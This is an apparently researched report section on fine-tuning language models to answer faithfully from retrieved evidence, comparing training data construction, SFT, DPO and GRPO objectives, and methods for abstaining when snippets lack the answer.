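If training examples that don't need the supplied text make models rely on it less, adding useful text to the examples should help. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, trained two versions of each of several base models on the same roughly 29,000 requests and responses, one with relevant passages added and one without. They then gave both versions passages and compared their answers on 11 tests.

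The table gives the average score on all 11 tests and the score on one of them, a conflict test built from Natural Questions. For the two largest models, the researchers used LoRA, a less compute-intensive method that trains a small set of added weights.

| Base model | All tests, trained without passages | All tests, trained with passages | Conflict test, without | Conflict test, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
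| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 60.9 | 66.0 | 60.5 | 79.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66.4 | 71.6 | 65.2 | 83.1 |

In the three smaller models, training with passages raised the overall average by 5.5 points. The paper also reports a gain of 8.6 points on the two tests designed to expose poor use of the text, but nearly all of that comes from the conflict test, where the average gain was 15.1 points. The average gain was only 2.0 points on the other test, which uses sets of complex, interrelated passages. Scores fell in 5 of the 33 comparisons.

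The version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with passages attended most to the passage for 60.6% of the words it wrote, compared with 23.6% for the other version, which more often attended to what it had already written.

Including passages in the training helped when the model learned to predict only the response. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict the passages too, its average score fell to 55.9, below the 57.7 of the version trained without passages. They suggest that the model then stores the passages in its weights instead of learning to use them.

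Models trained with passages did worse when they had to answer from memory, with no text supplied. For the shop this is a small drawback, and training with passages also has an advantage. When the researchers trained models on deliberately false facts, those that saw the facts in passages memorised them less than those that learned them from the answers alone. This may lower the risk of an assistant repeating an old returns period.

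An assistant that must also answer general questions needs both abilities. Among single models, an even mix of examples with and without passages gave the best balance. Keeping two models, and choosing between them according to whether the prompt contained a passage, averaged 56.7 against 55.6 for a mixed model, a small gain for the extra work of running two models.

Lee and colleagues found no loss on seven tests of general language ability, but those tests mostly involve choosing an answer or completing a text, so a model can do well on them and still be a worse assistant. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna 7B on tasks that depend on supplied text. The model became more faithful, but its instruction-following scores fell by 37.9%. Shorter answers do not fully explain the drop, because scores also fell among answers of similar length.

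These results may be compatible with the finding that training only on Alpaca examples with supplied text did not stop reliance on that text from falling. Lee and colleagues compared finished models and did not track their reliance during training. A model trained with passages could reach a higher peak, lose some of the gain, and still finish ahead of one trained without them.

### How far this applies to commercial models

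Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on the leading commercial models, because the developers don't release the untuned versions or the training data. Goyal and colleagues give two examples of OpenAI models ignoring an article they had been told to rely on. GPT-4o answered "thymine" where the article supported "guanine", and o1-mini answered "Kahlo" instead of "Klimt". These hand-picked examples show that the problem can occur in such models, but not how often it occurs or whether instruction tuning caused it.

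Size alone probably doesn't remove the effect, since training with passages helped the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model about as much as the smaller ones. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters on about 66,000 false statements, such as that London is the capital of France. Instruction-tuned models tended to accept fewer of these statements than base models did, and larger models tended to accept fewer than smaller ones.

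Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" influenced the models more than reports of what somebody's brother believes. But these were single sentences of the kind a user might write, and a model is often right not to rely on them. The gap that Pandere and colleagues found between base and tuned models mostly disappeared when the models were given full passages.

Current commercial models also go through preference training and reinforcement learning after supervised training of the kind in these studies. These later stages may include many tasks that a model can complete only by reading documents or search results. Most models in Jeripity Venkata's study followed a contradicting sentence almost every time, which is hard to reconcile with a large general loss of reliance on supplied text. Memory still interfered with GPT-5.2 in *Task Matters*, but neither study can separate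 the effect of instruction tuning from that of the rest of a model's training.

The cause that Goyal and colleagues identified probably carries over, since any training that rewards right answers also rewards recall when recall is enough. The size of the fall in Llama 2 7B almost certainly doesn't carry over. A shop that buys access to a finished model can't filter its original training data or add Wang and colleagues' marker, but in any further training it can leave out examples that the model already answers correctly without the snippets.

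## How a model is fine-tuned to answer from retrieved evidence

To fine-tune its assistant, the shop needs training examples, each with a customer's question, the snippets retrieved for it, and the answer the assistant should give. Published methods differ in how they build these examples and how they score the model's answers. How the examples are built seems to matter at least as much as the scoring, because a model can learn to ignore its snippets if the answers it trains on don't depend on them.

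### Building the training records

The shop starts with real questions, perhaps from old customer emails, and runs its own retriever on each one. It keeps everything retrieved, including distractors, because the assistant will face the same retrieval errors in use. A person or a language model then writes an answer using only those snippets. For some records, the shop also adds a copy that contains a counterfactual document.

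The table shows one record for the kettle and its counterfactual copy. The record keeps the retriever's order, with the phone page first.

| Part | Original record | Counterfactual copy |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Answer only from the snippets below." | The same |
| First snippet | "You may return a phone within 21 days of delivery." | The same |
| Second snippet | "You may return goods within 14 days of delivery. Goods must be unused." | "You may return goods within 45 days of delivery. Goods must be unused." |
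| Question | "How long do I have to return a kettle?" | The same |
| Faithful answer | "You have 14 days from delivery, and the kettle must be unused." | "You have 45 days from delivery, and the kettle must be unused." |
| Unfaithful answer | "You have 30 days to return it." | The same |
| Answer key | 14 days | 45 days |

Supervised training uses only answers that are faithful to the retrieved evidence. Preference training also uses unfaithful answers, and reinforcement learning checks the model's own answers against an answer key.

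The original record is already useful because the model would answer "30 days" from memory, which contradicts the snippet. If customers really could return a lamp within 30 days, the model could answer correctly from memory, so only a copy edited to give a different period would force it to use the snippet.

Many published recipes don't run a retriever at this stage. *An Empirical Study of Retrieval Augmented Generation with Chain-of-Thought* (2024) gives each question four distractors, picked at random from the question's other reference documents or, if there is only one, from other questions' documents. A random page about gift cards is much easier to reject than the phone page. In *Leveraging the Domain Adaptation of Retrieval Augmented Generation Models for Question Answering*, Rakin, Shibly and colleagues (2024) came closer to real retrieval errors with data for a hotel assistant. For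 one model, they put the right passage in the prompt with the 19 others that keyword search ranked highest for the question.

Writing thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model draft them. For *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the question, the documents and the verified answer, and asked it for a chain of reasoning that quotes the documents word for word. One question asks where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The target answer quotes a passage linking the family to the Oberoi Group, quotes another that places the group's head office in Delhi, and then gives the answer. In the kettle example, the target answer might quote the 14-day sentence before stating the period.

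### Answers that the snippets really support

The clearest evidence on the quality of training answers comes from knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT). In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned two T5 models and three PaLM models, the largest with 540 billion parameters, on four public question sets. They then tested the models with edited passages, using only questions that all five could answer from memory.

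One of the sets, TriviaQA, gets its passages from a search system, and a passage may contain the answer's words without supporting the answer. Similarly, a shop page about delivery "within 14 days" contains the right number for the kettle but no information about returns.

The table gives the percentage of edited TriviaQA passages that the models followed after training on data of different quality. None of this training data included counterfactual documents.

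| Training data | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer as the target, whether or not the passage supports it | 15 | 37 |
| Filter that only looks for the answer's words in the passage | 20 | 51 |
| Stricter filters for whether the passage supports the answer | 33 | 54 |
| Stricter filters, and no TriviaQA data at all | 52 | 69 |

Cleaner data therefore more than tripled PaLM's context-following rate without any counterfactual examples. The rows also differ in the amount and kind of data, so the filters may not explain the whole increase. But the result is consistent with the one for ClimateGPT, where retraining without the least-supported answers made the model more faithful.

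### Making counterfactual documents

Most of KAFT's remaining gain came from counterfactual documents. When they were included in training, the largest PaLM model followed edited passages 24 times as often as the same model trained on the noisy data in the table's first row. To make these documents, Li, Rawat and colleagues prompted a T5 model to play "a game of writing fake answers". For a question about where Warsaw Pact officials met to dissolve the alliance, T5 replaced the answer "Hungary" with "Russia". Software discarded fake answers that were too long or too close to the original, then replaced every mention of the original answer in the passage with the fake one.

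Li, Rawat and colleagues found little sign that the model memorises the false answers and repeats them later. When they asked the trained models the same questions without a passage, the share of false answers rose by at most 1.1 percentage points, and in PaLM 540B only from 0.6 to 0.7%. The shop's assistant therefore probably won't start quoting 45 days from memory, especially if the edited copies use many different periods.

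Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) built the largest recent collection of such data, *Faithfulness-QA*. They made its 99,094 records from SQuAD and TriviaQA by swapping the name, date, number or place that answers each question for another of the same type. Their software drew replacements from a bank of 76,953 entries and needed about five and a half hours on one ordinary computer without a graphics processor. It succeeded on 56.7% of the questions and failed mostly because the answer was a descriptive phrase or a common noun.

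This takes little effort, but the quality checks are limited. All 200 records in an audit passed, but the audit covered only the SQuAD half and tested only mechanical properties, such as whether the new name appears in the passage. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that some edits are implausible. In one, the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois". Another of their three printed examples looks wrong in a way that would train a model to contradict its evidence. The answer to learn is Sri Lanka, but the excerpt of the edited passage still gives the rufiyaa as the currency of the Maldives.

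Name-swapped passages also have the weakness that Xie and colleagues criticised, since the rest of the text often points to the original answer. Ju and colleagues list the dataset, the software, the bank of names and an analysis of the data as their contributions, but no model trained on the data, so how well the records work is still unknown.

### When no snippet contains the answer

Retrievers sometimes miss the right page, so some training records will lack the evidence. KAFT and RAFT handle these records in opposite ways, and neither way suits the shop.

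In KAFT, the target is the answer the model gives from memory, followed by a label marking the context as irrelevant. If the retriever found only the phone page, the assistant would learn to reply "30 days (irrelevant context)". This is unfaithful, although the label warns the reader. KAFT also requires a separate dataset for each model, because each gives different answers from memory. But PaLM 540B trained this way was six times as good as the noisily trained version at not extracting an answer from a passage that didn't contain one.

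RAFT removes the right document from some of its training records but still asks for the correct answer, so that the model memorises facts about the domain. Zhang, Patil and colleagues found that this can help. The best share of records in which to keep the document varied from 40 to 100% across three datasets.

But records almost exactly like these made KAFT's models ignore passages. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Zhang, Patil and colleagues tested RAFT on the same document collection they trained it on, where a memorised answer stays correct. Li, Rawat and colleagues changed the documents and checked whether the answers changed too. A shop that revises its returns policy needs answers that change with the documents, so it should train the assistant to abstain on such records.

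### Three objectives

An objective turns the records into a number that training tries to improve. The three main ones reward different things.

Supervised fine-tuning rewards the model for giving a high probability to each token of the written answer:

L_SFT = −Σ log p_θ(y_i | x, z, y_1, …, y_{i−1})

As before, x is the question with its instructions, z the snippets and θ the weights. The sum covers only the answer tokens. The model still takes the question and snippets as input, but their tokens don't count toward the loss, because training on the snippets too can make a model worse at using them, as Lee, Yoon and colleagues found.

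Suppose the target is "14 days from delivery", and the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.2, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.7. The losses are 1.61, 0.05, 0.22 and 0.36, so "14" accounts for 72% of the total. In a long, polite answer, the number would account for a much smaller share, and more of the loss would come from the wording. Supervised training also includes no examples of the mistake to avoid, so a wrong number such as "30" becomes less likely only because "14" becomes more likely.

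Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses a faithful answer y⁺ and an unfaithful answer y⁻ to the same prompt:

L_DPO = −log σ(β [log(p_θ(y⁺ | x, z) / p_ref(y⁺ | x, z)) − log(p_θ(y⁻ | x, z) / p_ref(y⁻ | x, z))])

Here p_ref is the model before training, β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from that model, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at log 2, or 0.693. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of "14 days" and cutting the probability of "30 days" to a quarter of its starting value lowers the loss to 0.595. The DPO loss depends only on how the two ratios compare, so it also falls when both answers become less likely, as long as the unfaithful answer's probability falls by a larger factor. A falling loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model gives the faithful answer.

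Reinforcement learning needs no model answer, only a way to check what the model writes. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes G answers to one prompt, and each gets a reward r_j. The method compares each reward with the rest of the group:

A_j = (r_j − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training then raises

J = (1/G) Σ min(w_j A_j, clip(w_j, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_j) − β KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

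where w_j is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The clip limits how much the model gains from changing an answer's probability in one step, and the KL term penalises drift from the starting model. If two of four answers give 14 days and earn 3 points, and two give 30 days and earn 1, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four give 30 days, the rewards are equal and the group teaches the model nothing about the right answer. The model therefore has to get a question right occasionally before this method can help.

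The model can word its answer in different ways, which is an advantage over training it to copy a reference answer. But an answer with errors also gets full marks if the check misses them.

### True and misleading snippets side by side

*Finetune-RAG* (Lee, Lin and Tan, 2025) uses supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to answer from a true passage when the prompt also contains a false one. Its 1,653 examples come from legal documents, scientific papers, news and technical reports. Each pairs a true passage with a fictitious one written by GPT-4o, which also wrote the target answer from the true passage alone. Lee, Lin and Tan trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 80% of the examples in 20 steps of 64 records, about one pass through them.

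GPT-4o then judged the answers to the test questions. An answer passed if it contained only information from the true passage, even if it answered only part of the question. The pass rate rose from 76.97% before training to 98.18% after, or roughly 35 more passes on a test set of about 165 questions. The paper calls this a 21.2% improvement, but it is a gain of 21.2 percentage points. The prompt included an instruction to use only the provided information both before and after training, so the gain was in addition to any effect of that instruction.

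What the model learned is less clear. An answer drawn from the fictitious passage would be false but still faithful to a snippet, so the training teaches the model which snippet to trust. It can only do that if something in the text distinguishes the two. In practice this might be a date or the name of a similar company. But GPT-4o wrote every misleading passage, so the model may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. Lee, Lin and Tan acknowledge that these passages may differ from real retrieval errors. A shop that still has last year's returns page in its collection would need training records in which the date distinguishes the old page from the current one.

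They also compared a plain prompt format, which listed each file's name and text, with one that wrapped the same material in nested XML tags. Plain prompts ended at 98.18% and XML prompts at 96.97%, a difference of about two answers, which is far too small to show that either is better. The XML version fell to 52.73% after two training steps before recovering to 95.76% by the sixth, so judging such a run from its first few steps would be unwise.

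### Faithful answers against stubborn ones

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) use preference training to make a model follow the text it is given when that text conflicts with what the model has already learned. They took facts about popular subjects from Wikidata, had GPT-4 write a description of about 100 words for each, and replaced the key fact with a false one. They call an answer "faithful" if it follows the edited text and "stubborn" if it relies on the real fact. In one example, the edited text makes the footballer Bobby Moore an American and Željko Komšić the US president. Asked who heads the state of which Moore is a citizen, a faithful model combines the two edited facts to reach Komšić, while a stubborn answer ends with Charles III.

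The table gives the context-following rate, in percent, on questions with one edited fact and one step of reasoning. The supervised models were trained only on the faithful answers.

| Model | Before training | Supervised | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 61.5 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 35.8 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 39.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 24.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

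The often-quoted gains of 35 to 280% are relative increases, averaged over this task and two harder tasks that require several steps of reasoning. The gains also carried over to Natural Questions passages with swapped names, where the four models followed 89 to 98% of the edits, up from 51 to 61%.

Bi and colleagues' conclusion that supervised training can't teach this behaviour well seems too strong. Supervised training worked for KAFT, and Minder and colleagues found that about 2,000 examples were enough to change how Llama chose its source. The supervised scores in the table barely moved for any model, which suggests that this particular training run changed the models very little. In a later comparison on the same benchmark, supervised training on other data came within 3 points of Context-DPO.

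The choice of unfaithful answer probably also matters. Context-DPO builds its unfaithful answers from sentence templates, so some may contain mistakes the model would never make. *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve* (2025) instead has the model answer without the supporting passages and uses the resulting sentences as negative examples. In the kettle example, this would produce the model's own "30 days". The method also trains on one sentence at a time, because a long answer can mix faithful and unfaithful sentences. If an assistant gets the returns period right and then invents free postage, a single label for the whole answer doesn't identify the wrong sentence.

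### Synthetic questions and checkable rewards

CANOE uses reinforcement learning and no human labels. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, started from about 30,000 Wikidata facts and had GPT-4o write passages and questions around them. The resulting 10,000 training questions are of four kinds:

- The passage states the answer directly.
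- The answer requires two to four steps of reasoning.
- The prompt mixes passages from up to three different questions.
- The passage contradicts a real fact.

For each question, the model writes its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. It can earn one point for a short answer that exactly matches the key, one for following the required format, and one for the long answer. Software can't check the long answer by matching words, so the method replaces the passage with the long answer, asks the question again, and awards the third point if the model now produces the right short answer.

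The check on the long answer mattered. When Si and colleagues used standard GRPO on the short-answer data, the model began copying fragments of the text even when a task called for full sentences. Its long answers scored 23.5 for quality, as judged by GPT-4o, compared with 79.7 for full CANOE and 64.3 before training.

This check can miss unsupported additions, because a long answer that adds free postage to the 14 days still leads to the right short answer and earns the point. Even so, the share of news summaries with no unsupported statement rose from 64.2% to 74.4% in Llama 3 8B.

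The same study compared several kinds of training on Llama 3 8B. The first three columns below give accuracy as a percentage, and the last gives the percentage of summaries in which the article supports every statement.

| Training | Edited facts (ConFiQA) | False science (FaithEval) | Real retrieved passages | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 52.0 | 44.8 | 64.2 |
| Supervised | 70.3 | 43.0 | 21.0 | 62.2 |
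| Context-DPO | 72.9 | 37.5 | 43.8 | 65.2 |
| CANOE | 80.9 | 74.6 | 51.7 | 74.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning, standard GRPO and CANOE all improved results on edited facts, which resemble their training data. Only CANOE clearly improved results on the other tests, and supervised fine-tuning substantially lowered the score on one of them. Across the five short-answer tests, the supervised model averaged 52.0%, compared with 51.9% before training, although it was trained on the same 10,000 questions as CANOE. Standard GRPO on the same kind of data reached 66.6%, and full CANOE reached 73.1%.

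This is fairly good evidence for reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, but the models differed in more than their training objective. CANOE's models reason before they answer, while the supervised models were trained on records containing only a passage, a question and a short answer. Supervised training on full explanations, as in RAFT, might have done better.

The variety of questions also contributed to accuracy. Replacing the counterfactual questions with factual ones lowered average short-answer accuracy from 73.1% to 67.8%. Replacing the multi-step questions with straightforward ones lowered it to 69.4%, and replacing the mixed-passage questions with straightforward ones lowered it to 70.2%.

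The headline gain of 22.6 points for Llama 3 8B overstates the improvement in faithfulness, because short answers had to match the key exactly to count as correct. On unedited Wikidata questions, exact matches rose from 11.4% to 82.7%, but the share of answers that contained the right name rose only from 59.3% to 84.9%. Much of the extra rise in exact matches came from the trained model learning to answer in a few words. By the looser measure, the overall gain was 16.2 points.

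### A general skill or a fit with one pipeline

Fine-tuning could help the shop by teaching the model to use whatever evidence it gets, or by fitting the model to the target pipeline's typical retrieval errors, prompt format, and domain vocabulary and answer style. The difference affects the cost because a shop could get the general skill from a model somebody else has trained, but would have to train a pipeline-specific model itself and perhaps retrain it whenever the pipeline changed.

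To isolate the effect of matching the training data to the target pipeline, a study could train two copies of one model on the same number of equally well-supported records. One copy would train on the pipeline's own snippets, format and questions, and the other on general ones. Both would then answer new questions in the target pipeline. None of the studies described here makes this comparison, so they can't establish the size of the effect, but several provide evidence on parts of the question.

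Models can clearly learn a general skill of answering from the text they are given. CANOE's training passages were all synthetic, yet its models improved on news summaries and on real retrieved passages. The gains on retrieved passages were only 3.4 to 6.9 points across three models, compared with 14 to 40 points on edited facts. Some of that difference may arise because real retrieved passages are messier than the ones used in training. But retrieved passages also don't always contain the answer, and better reading can't fix that.

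Salesforce's *Building Contextually Faithful RAG Applications with SFR-RAG* describes a commercial model with 9 billion parameters, trained to ignore distractors, cite its sources and recognise when the retrieved text lacks an answer. Salesforce reports that the model had the best results on three of seven question-answering benchmarks, ahead of GPT-4o, and outscored the models it was compared with on all three parts of FaithEval. Its prompt format keeps retrieved text separate from the user's messages and the model's replies. Salesforce argues that this makes training simpler and applications more reliable, but reports no separate test of the format's effect.

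In one KAFT comparison, training on data from the target domain made models less likely to follow the passages they were given. The models in the bottom row of the KAFT table never trained on TriviaQA, but they followed edited TriviaQA passages more often than models that did (52% against 33% for PaLM 62B). The TriviaQA records contained too many answers that their passages didn't support. Records from the shop's own retriever will have the same fault unless somebody checks that the snippets support each answer.

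RAFT's results help separate the effect of fine-tuning on a domain from the effect of learning to use documents. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B scored 0.03% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, even with the documents in its prompt. Zhang, Patil and colleagues attribute the low scores to an answer style that didn't match the expected one, which is more plausible than an inability to read the documents. Some of the gain from fine-tuning on a domain therefore comes from learning the expected answer style.

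The table compares three kinds of fine-tuning on the same domains. Every model had documents in its prompt during the test. The scores are percentages. In the three "hub" tests, the model has to write code that calls a suitable machine-learning model.

| Test | Trained on questions and answers only | Trained with documents | Trained with documents and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 4.4 | 25.6 | 35.3 |
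| HuggingFace Hub | 42.6 | 59.1 | 74.0 |
| TensorFlow Hub | 60.3 | 83.2 | 86.9 |
| Torch Hub | 82.8 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| PubMed (medical research) | 71.6 | 68.3 | 73.3 |

With the domain held constant, adding documents to the training prompts raised the score by 16 to 23 points on three tests. It made little difference on Torch Hub and lowered the score on PubMed, whose yes-or-no questions leave less room for improvement. So training on the shop's past questions and answers without the snippets would probably lose much of this benefit.

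Training may not need to match the pipeline's number of documents exactly. When Zhang, Patil and colleagues always supplied the retriever's top three documents at test time, the best number of documents in training was four for Natural Questions, three for TriviaQA and two for HotpotQA. Training with the right document alone often gave worse results, so some distractors seem to help.

The hotel study comes closest to training a whole pipeline. Rakin and colleagues adapted Lewis and colleagues' 2020 system using 50,139 hotel passages and about 15,000 training questions. To test for hallucinations, they put false information into 63 passages and wrote 90 questions about them, plus ten questions that no passage covered. Human assessors then sorted the answers without knowing which system had written them.

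| System | Right answer in the top five passages (%) | Hallucinated answers (of 100) | Fully correct answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, not adapted | 11.2 | 29 | 40 |
| Question encoder and generator trained together | 20.0 | 23 | 26 |
| Retriever adapted first | 24.0 | 20 | 22 |
| Retriever and generator trained together throughout | 24.4 | 15 | 18 |

A fifth system, which used a different design and kept its retriever fixed, hallucinated in 26 answers. With only 100 questions, the drop from 29 to 23 could easily be due to chance, though the drop to 15 probably isn't. The adapted systems also gave fewer fully correct answers and many more ambiguous or incomplete ones, so part of the reduction may come from vaguer answers that are harder to fault.

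These results don't isolate the effect of fitting the model to its pipeline either. No system got the same amount of training on general questions. The adapted retrievers also found the right passage about twice as often as the original, so some of the improvement must have come from better snippets rather than better use of them. The generator was BART, which is much older and smaller than the models behind current assistants.

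Rakin and colleagues report hallucinated answers to all ten questions that no passage covered. If that was true of every system, hallucinations on the other 90 questions fell from 19 to 5, a much larger proportional drop than in the totals. Adaptation would then not have helped with the questions the model should have declined to answer.

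## Declining to answer when the snippets are not enough

In a knowledge conflict, the snippets contradict the remembered answer. If the retriever misses Snippet A, nothing in the prompt contradicts "30 days", and the model has to detect that the returns period for kettles is missing. To do that, it must rule out every snippet, including any with a number that could be mistaken for that period.

### What counts as enough

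*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines enough evidence without requiring knowledge of the right answer. A question Q with snippets C has sufficient context if and only if some A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C. "Plausible" means an answer of the right kind, such as a length of time for the kettle question.

Suppose the shop's retriever returns these three snippets:

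> Phone department: "You may return a phone within 21 days of delivery."
>
> Delivery page: "We deliver kettles within 14 days."
>
> Refunds page: "We refund a returned kettle within five days of receiving it."

All three snippets are relevant, and two mention kettles, but together they don't give the returns period for kettles. A fourth snippet stating that kettles have the same returns period as phones would make the context sufficient, because under the definition a model can combine facts as long as it doesn't invent the link between them. The forgotten policy page, which gives 45 days, would also make the context sufficient, although the answer would be false.

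Some cases are harder to judge. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to name Ali's country, since there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, there is enough information to answer.

### How often models answer anyway

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label the snippets in each case as sufficient or insufficient. The prompt contained one worked example and told the model to list the steps needed to reach an answer, work through them, then give a label. On 115 difficult cases that people had labelled by hand, Gemini's labels were correct 93% of the time. Labelling snippets as sufficient whenever they contained the reference answer's words was correct 81% of the time, but this method requires knowing the answer.

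Gemini labeled the context insufficient for 55% of the sampled questions in Musique, a dataset that requires several steps of reasoning, and for 23% of those in FreshQA, which comes with hand-picked web pages.

The table shows five models' results on the hand-labelled cases, in percent. The first three columns cover the 52 cases with insufficient context, and the last covers the 63 with sufficient context.

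| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong despite sufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 | 12.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 | 25.4 |

The ranking means little because these models date from 2024 and a single answer changes a score in the first three columns by about 2 points. Still, every model gave a wrong answer in at least 15% of the cases where it should have abstained.

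The study counts any correct answer as a success, because Joren and colleagues want models to combine the snippets with what they already know. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In others, the model filled a gap from memory, as when the snippets listed a film's actresses but not the role one of them had played on television. Such answers are correct but not faithful to the snippets, and counting them as failures raises GPT-4o's failure rate from 15.4% to 38.5%.

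The study also reports that models abstain less when given snippets. Abstention fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These figures seem to come from FreshQA, where the snippets were sufficient for 77% of the questions. Much of the drop is therefore desirable, although Joren and colleagues call it paradoxical. The wrong answers in the table are better evidence of a problem.

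### What a prompt achieves

In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) tested prompts on questions whose evidence they had removed. They turned four Singapore government sources, on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving rules, into 331 question-answer pairs with as little overlap as possible. For each question, they removed its own entry and gave GPT-4o either the five most similar remaining entries or all of them, so the right response was always to abstain.

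They compared three prompts. The basic instruction was to cite a fact, or to write "no citation" if none was relevant. The conservative instruction was to rely strictly on the context and otherwise reply "I don't know". The third prompt presented the entries as somebody's opinions, as in the "Bob said" prompt of Zhou and colleagues. The last column of the table combines the abstention rate with the share of the remaining answers that were mostly incorrect.

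| Prompt | Abstained, five entries (%) | Abstained, all entries (%) | Mostly incorrect answers, five entries (% of all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 40.2 | 26.6 | 42 |
| Conservative | 60.7 | 49.2 | 26 |
| Opinion | 38.4 | 32.0 | 46 |

The conservative prompt helped a great deal, but about a quarter of all questions still got a mostly incorrect answer. The opinion prompt did no better than the basic one with five entries, although it had beaten a direct instruction on knowledge conflicts. This is probably because attributing the text to a speaker helps a model choose between two answers, but here the text contains no answer.

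GPT-4o abstained less often when it had more text to search, which fits the idea that a model must rule out every snippet to notice that the answer is missing. It did much worse than the model in *In RAG We Trust?*, which always abstained, but that model had off-topic passages. Foo and colleagues supplied neighbouring facts from the same policy area, which is closer to what a retriever returns when it misses the right page. Models in FaithEval also often failed to notice missing evidence.

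With the conservative prompt and five entries, the abstention rate ranged from 51% on pension questions to 84% on questions about driving rules. The pension source was repetitive, so some remaining entries may have contained the answer. That can't explain most of the gap, because only 31% of the pension answers were even partly correct. A larger limitation is that the test included only questions whose evidence had been removed. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so the test doesn't measure how many good answers the conservative prompt would prevent.

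Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, told base and instruction-tuned versions of four older, smaller open models to extract the answer from retrieved documents, or to reply "NO-RES" if no document contained it. When given one document that lacked the answer to a TriviaQA question, the instruction-tuned Llama 2 7B replied "NO-RES" only 30.2% of the time, and the base version seldom did. Both gave that reply less often as the number of documents grew.

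The base version nevertheless scored higher on accuracy, the usual measure. With one document, it answered 55.9% of TriviaQA questions correctly, against 32.6% for the tuned version without its chat template. Part of that lead came from not following the "NO-RES" instruction, since the base model often gave the right answer from memory when no document contained it, and those answers counted as correct. But base models still scored higher when the researchers removed the instruction, so this doesn't explain the whole lead. Someone choosing between these two models on accuracy alone would pick the one that almost never reports that the answer is missing from the documents.

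### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Joren and colleagues tried to fine-tune Mistral 7B Instruct to abstain. For Musique and HotPotQA separately, they took 2,000 questions with their snippets and prepared three versions of the data. The first kept every reference answer. The second changed 400 randomly chosen answers to "I don't know". The third made the same change to 400 answers, but only for questions whose snippets were insufficient according to the automatic labels. The table gives percentages.

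| Training data | Musique: right | Abstained | Wrong | HotPotQA: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 11.8 | 59.4 | 46.6 | 9.2 | 44.2 |
| All reference answers | 31.4 | 0 | 68.6 | 43.4 | 0 | 56.6 |
| 400 random refusals | 23.0 | 1.2 | 75.8 | 41.6 | 0.8 | 57.6 |
| 400 refusals, insufficient snippets | 23.0 | 2.2 | 74.8 | 41.2 | 2.0 | 56.8 |

Every fine-tuned version abstained less than the model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can raise abstention, as the paper's introduction suggests, but only compared with training that included no refusals.

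The third version of the data probably failed because its examples contradicted each other. Only about 44% of the HotPotQA examples had sufficient context, so roughly 1,100 of the 2,000 lacked it. The researchers changed the answer to an abstention in 400 of those and left the reference answer in the other 700, so nearly twice as many taught the model to answer without enough evidence as taught it to abstain. They also kept whichever saved version of the model gave the most right answers, which favours a model that always answers. Other kinds of training can also reduce abstention, including distillation, in which a model learns from a larger model's answers.

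Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) introduced Trust-Align in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*. The method treats a question as answerable if the retrieved documents support at least one claim in the reference answer. For any other question, the preferred response is a refusal. To make unanswerable examples, the researchers chose documents that resembled the supporting ones but didn't answer the question. They paired the preferred responses with real mistakes by a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, and used about 19,000 of these pairs for direct preference optimisation.

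They tested the result on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, with five retrieved documents per question. They also tested FRONT, an earlier method that trains models to cite their sources. The counts in the table follow from the answer rates and refusal scores they report.

| Model | Method | Answered, of 610 answerable | Answered, of 338 unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Prompt with two examples | 13 | 1 |
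| Llama 3 8B | FRONT | 609 | 330 |
| Llama 3 8B | Trust-Align | 416 | 119 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Prompt with two examples | 594 | 279 |
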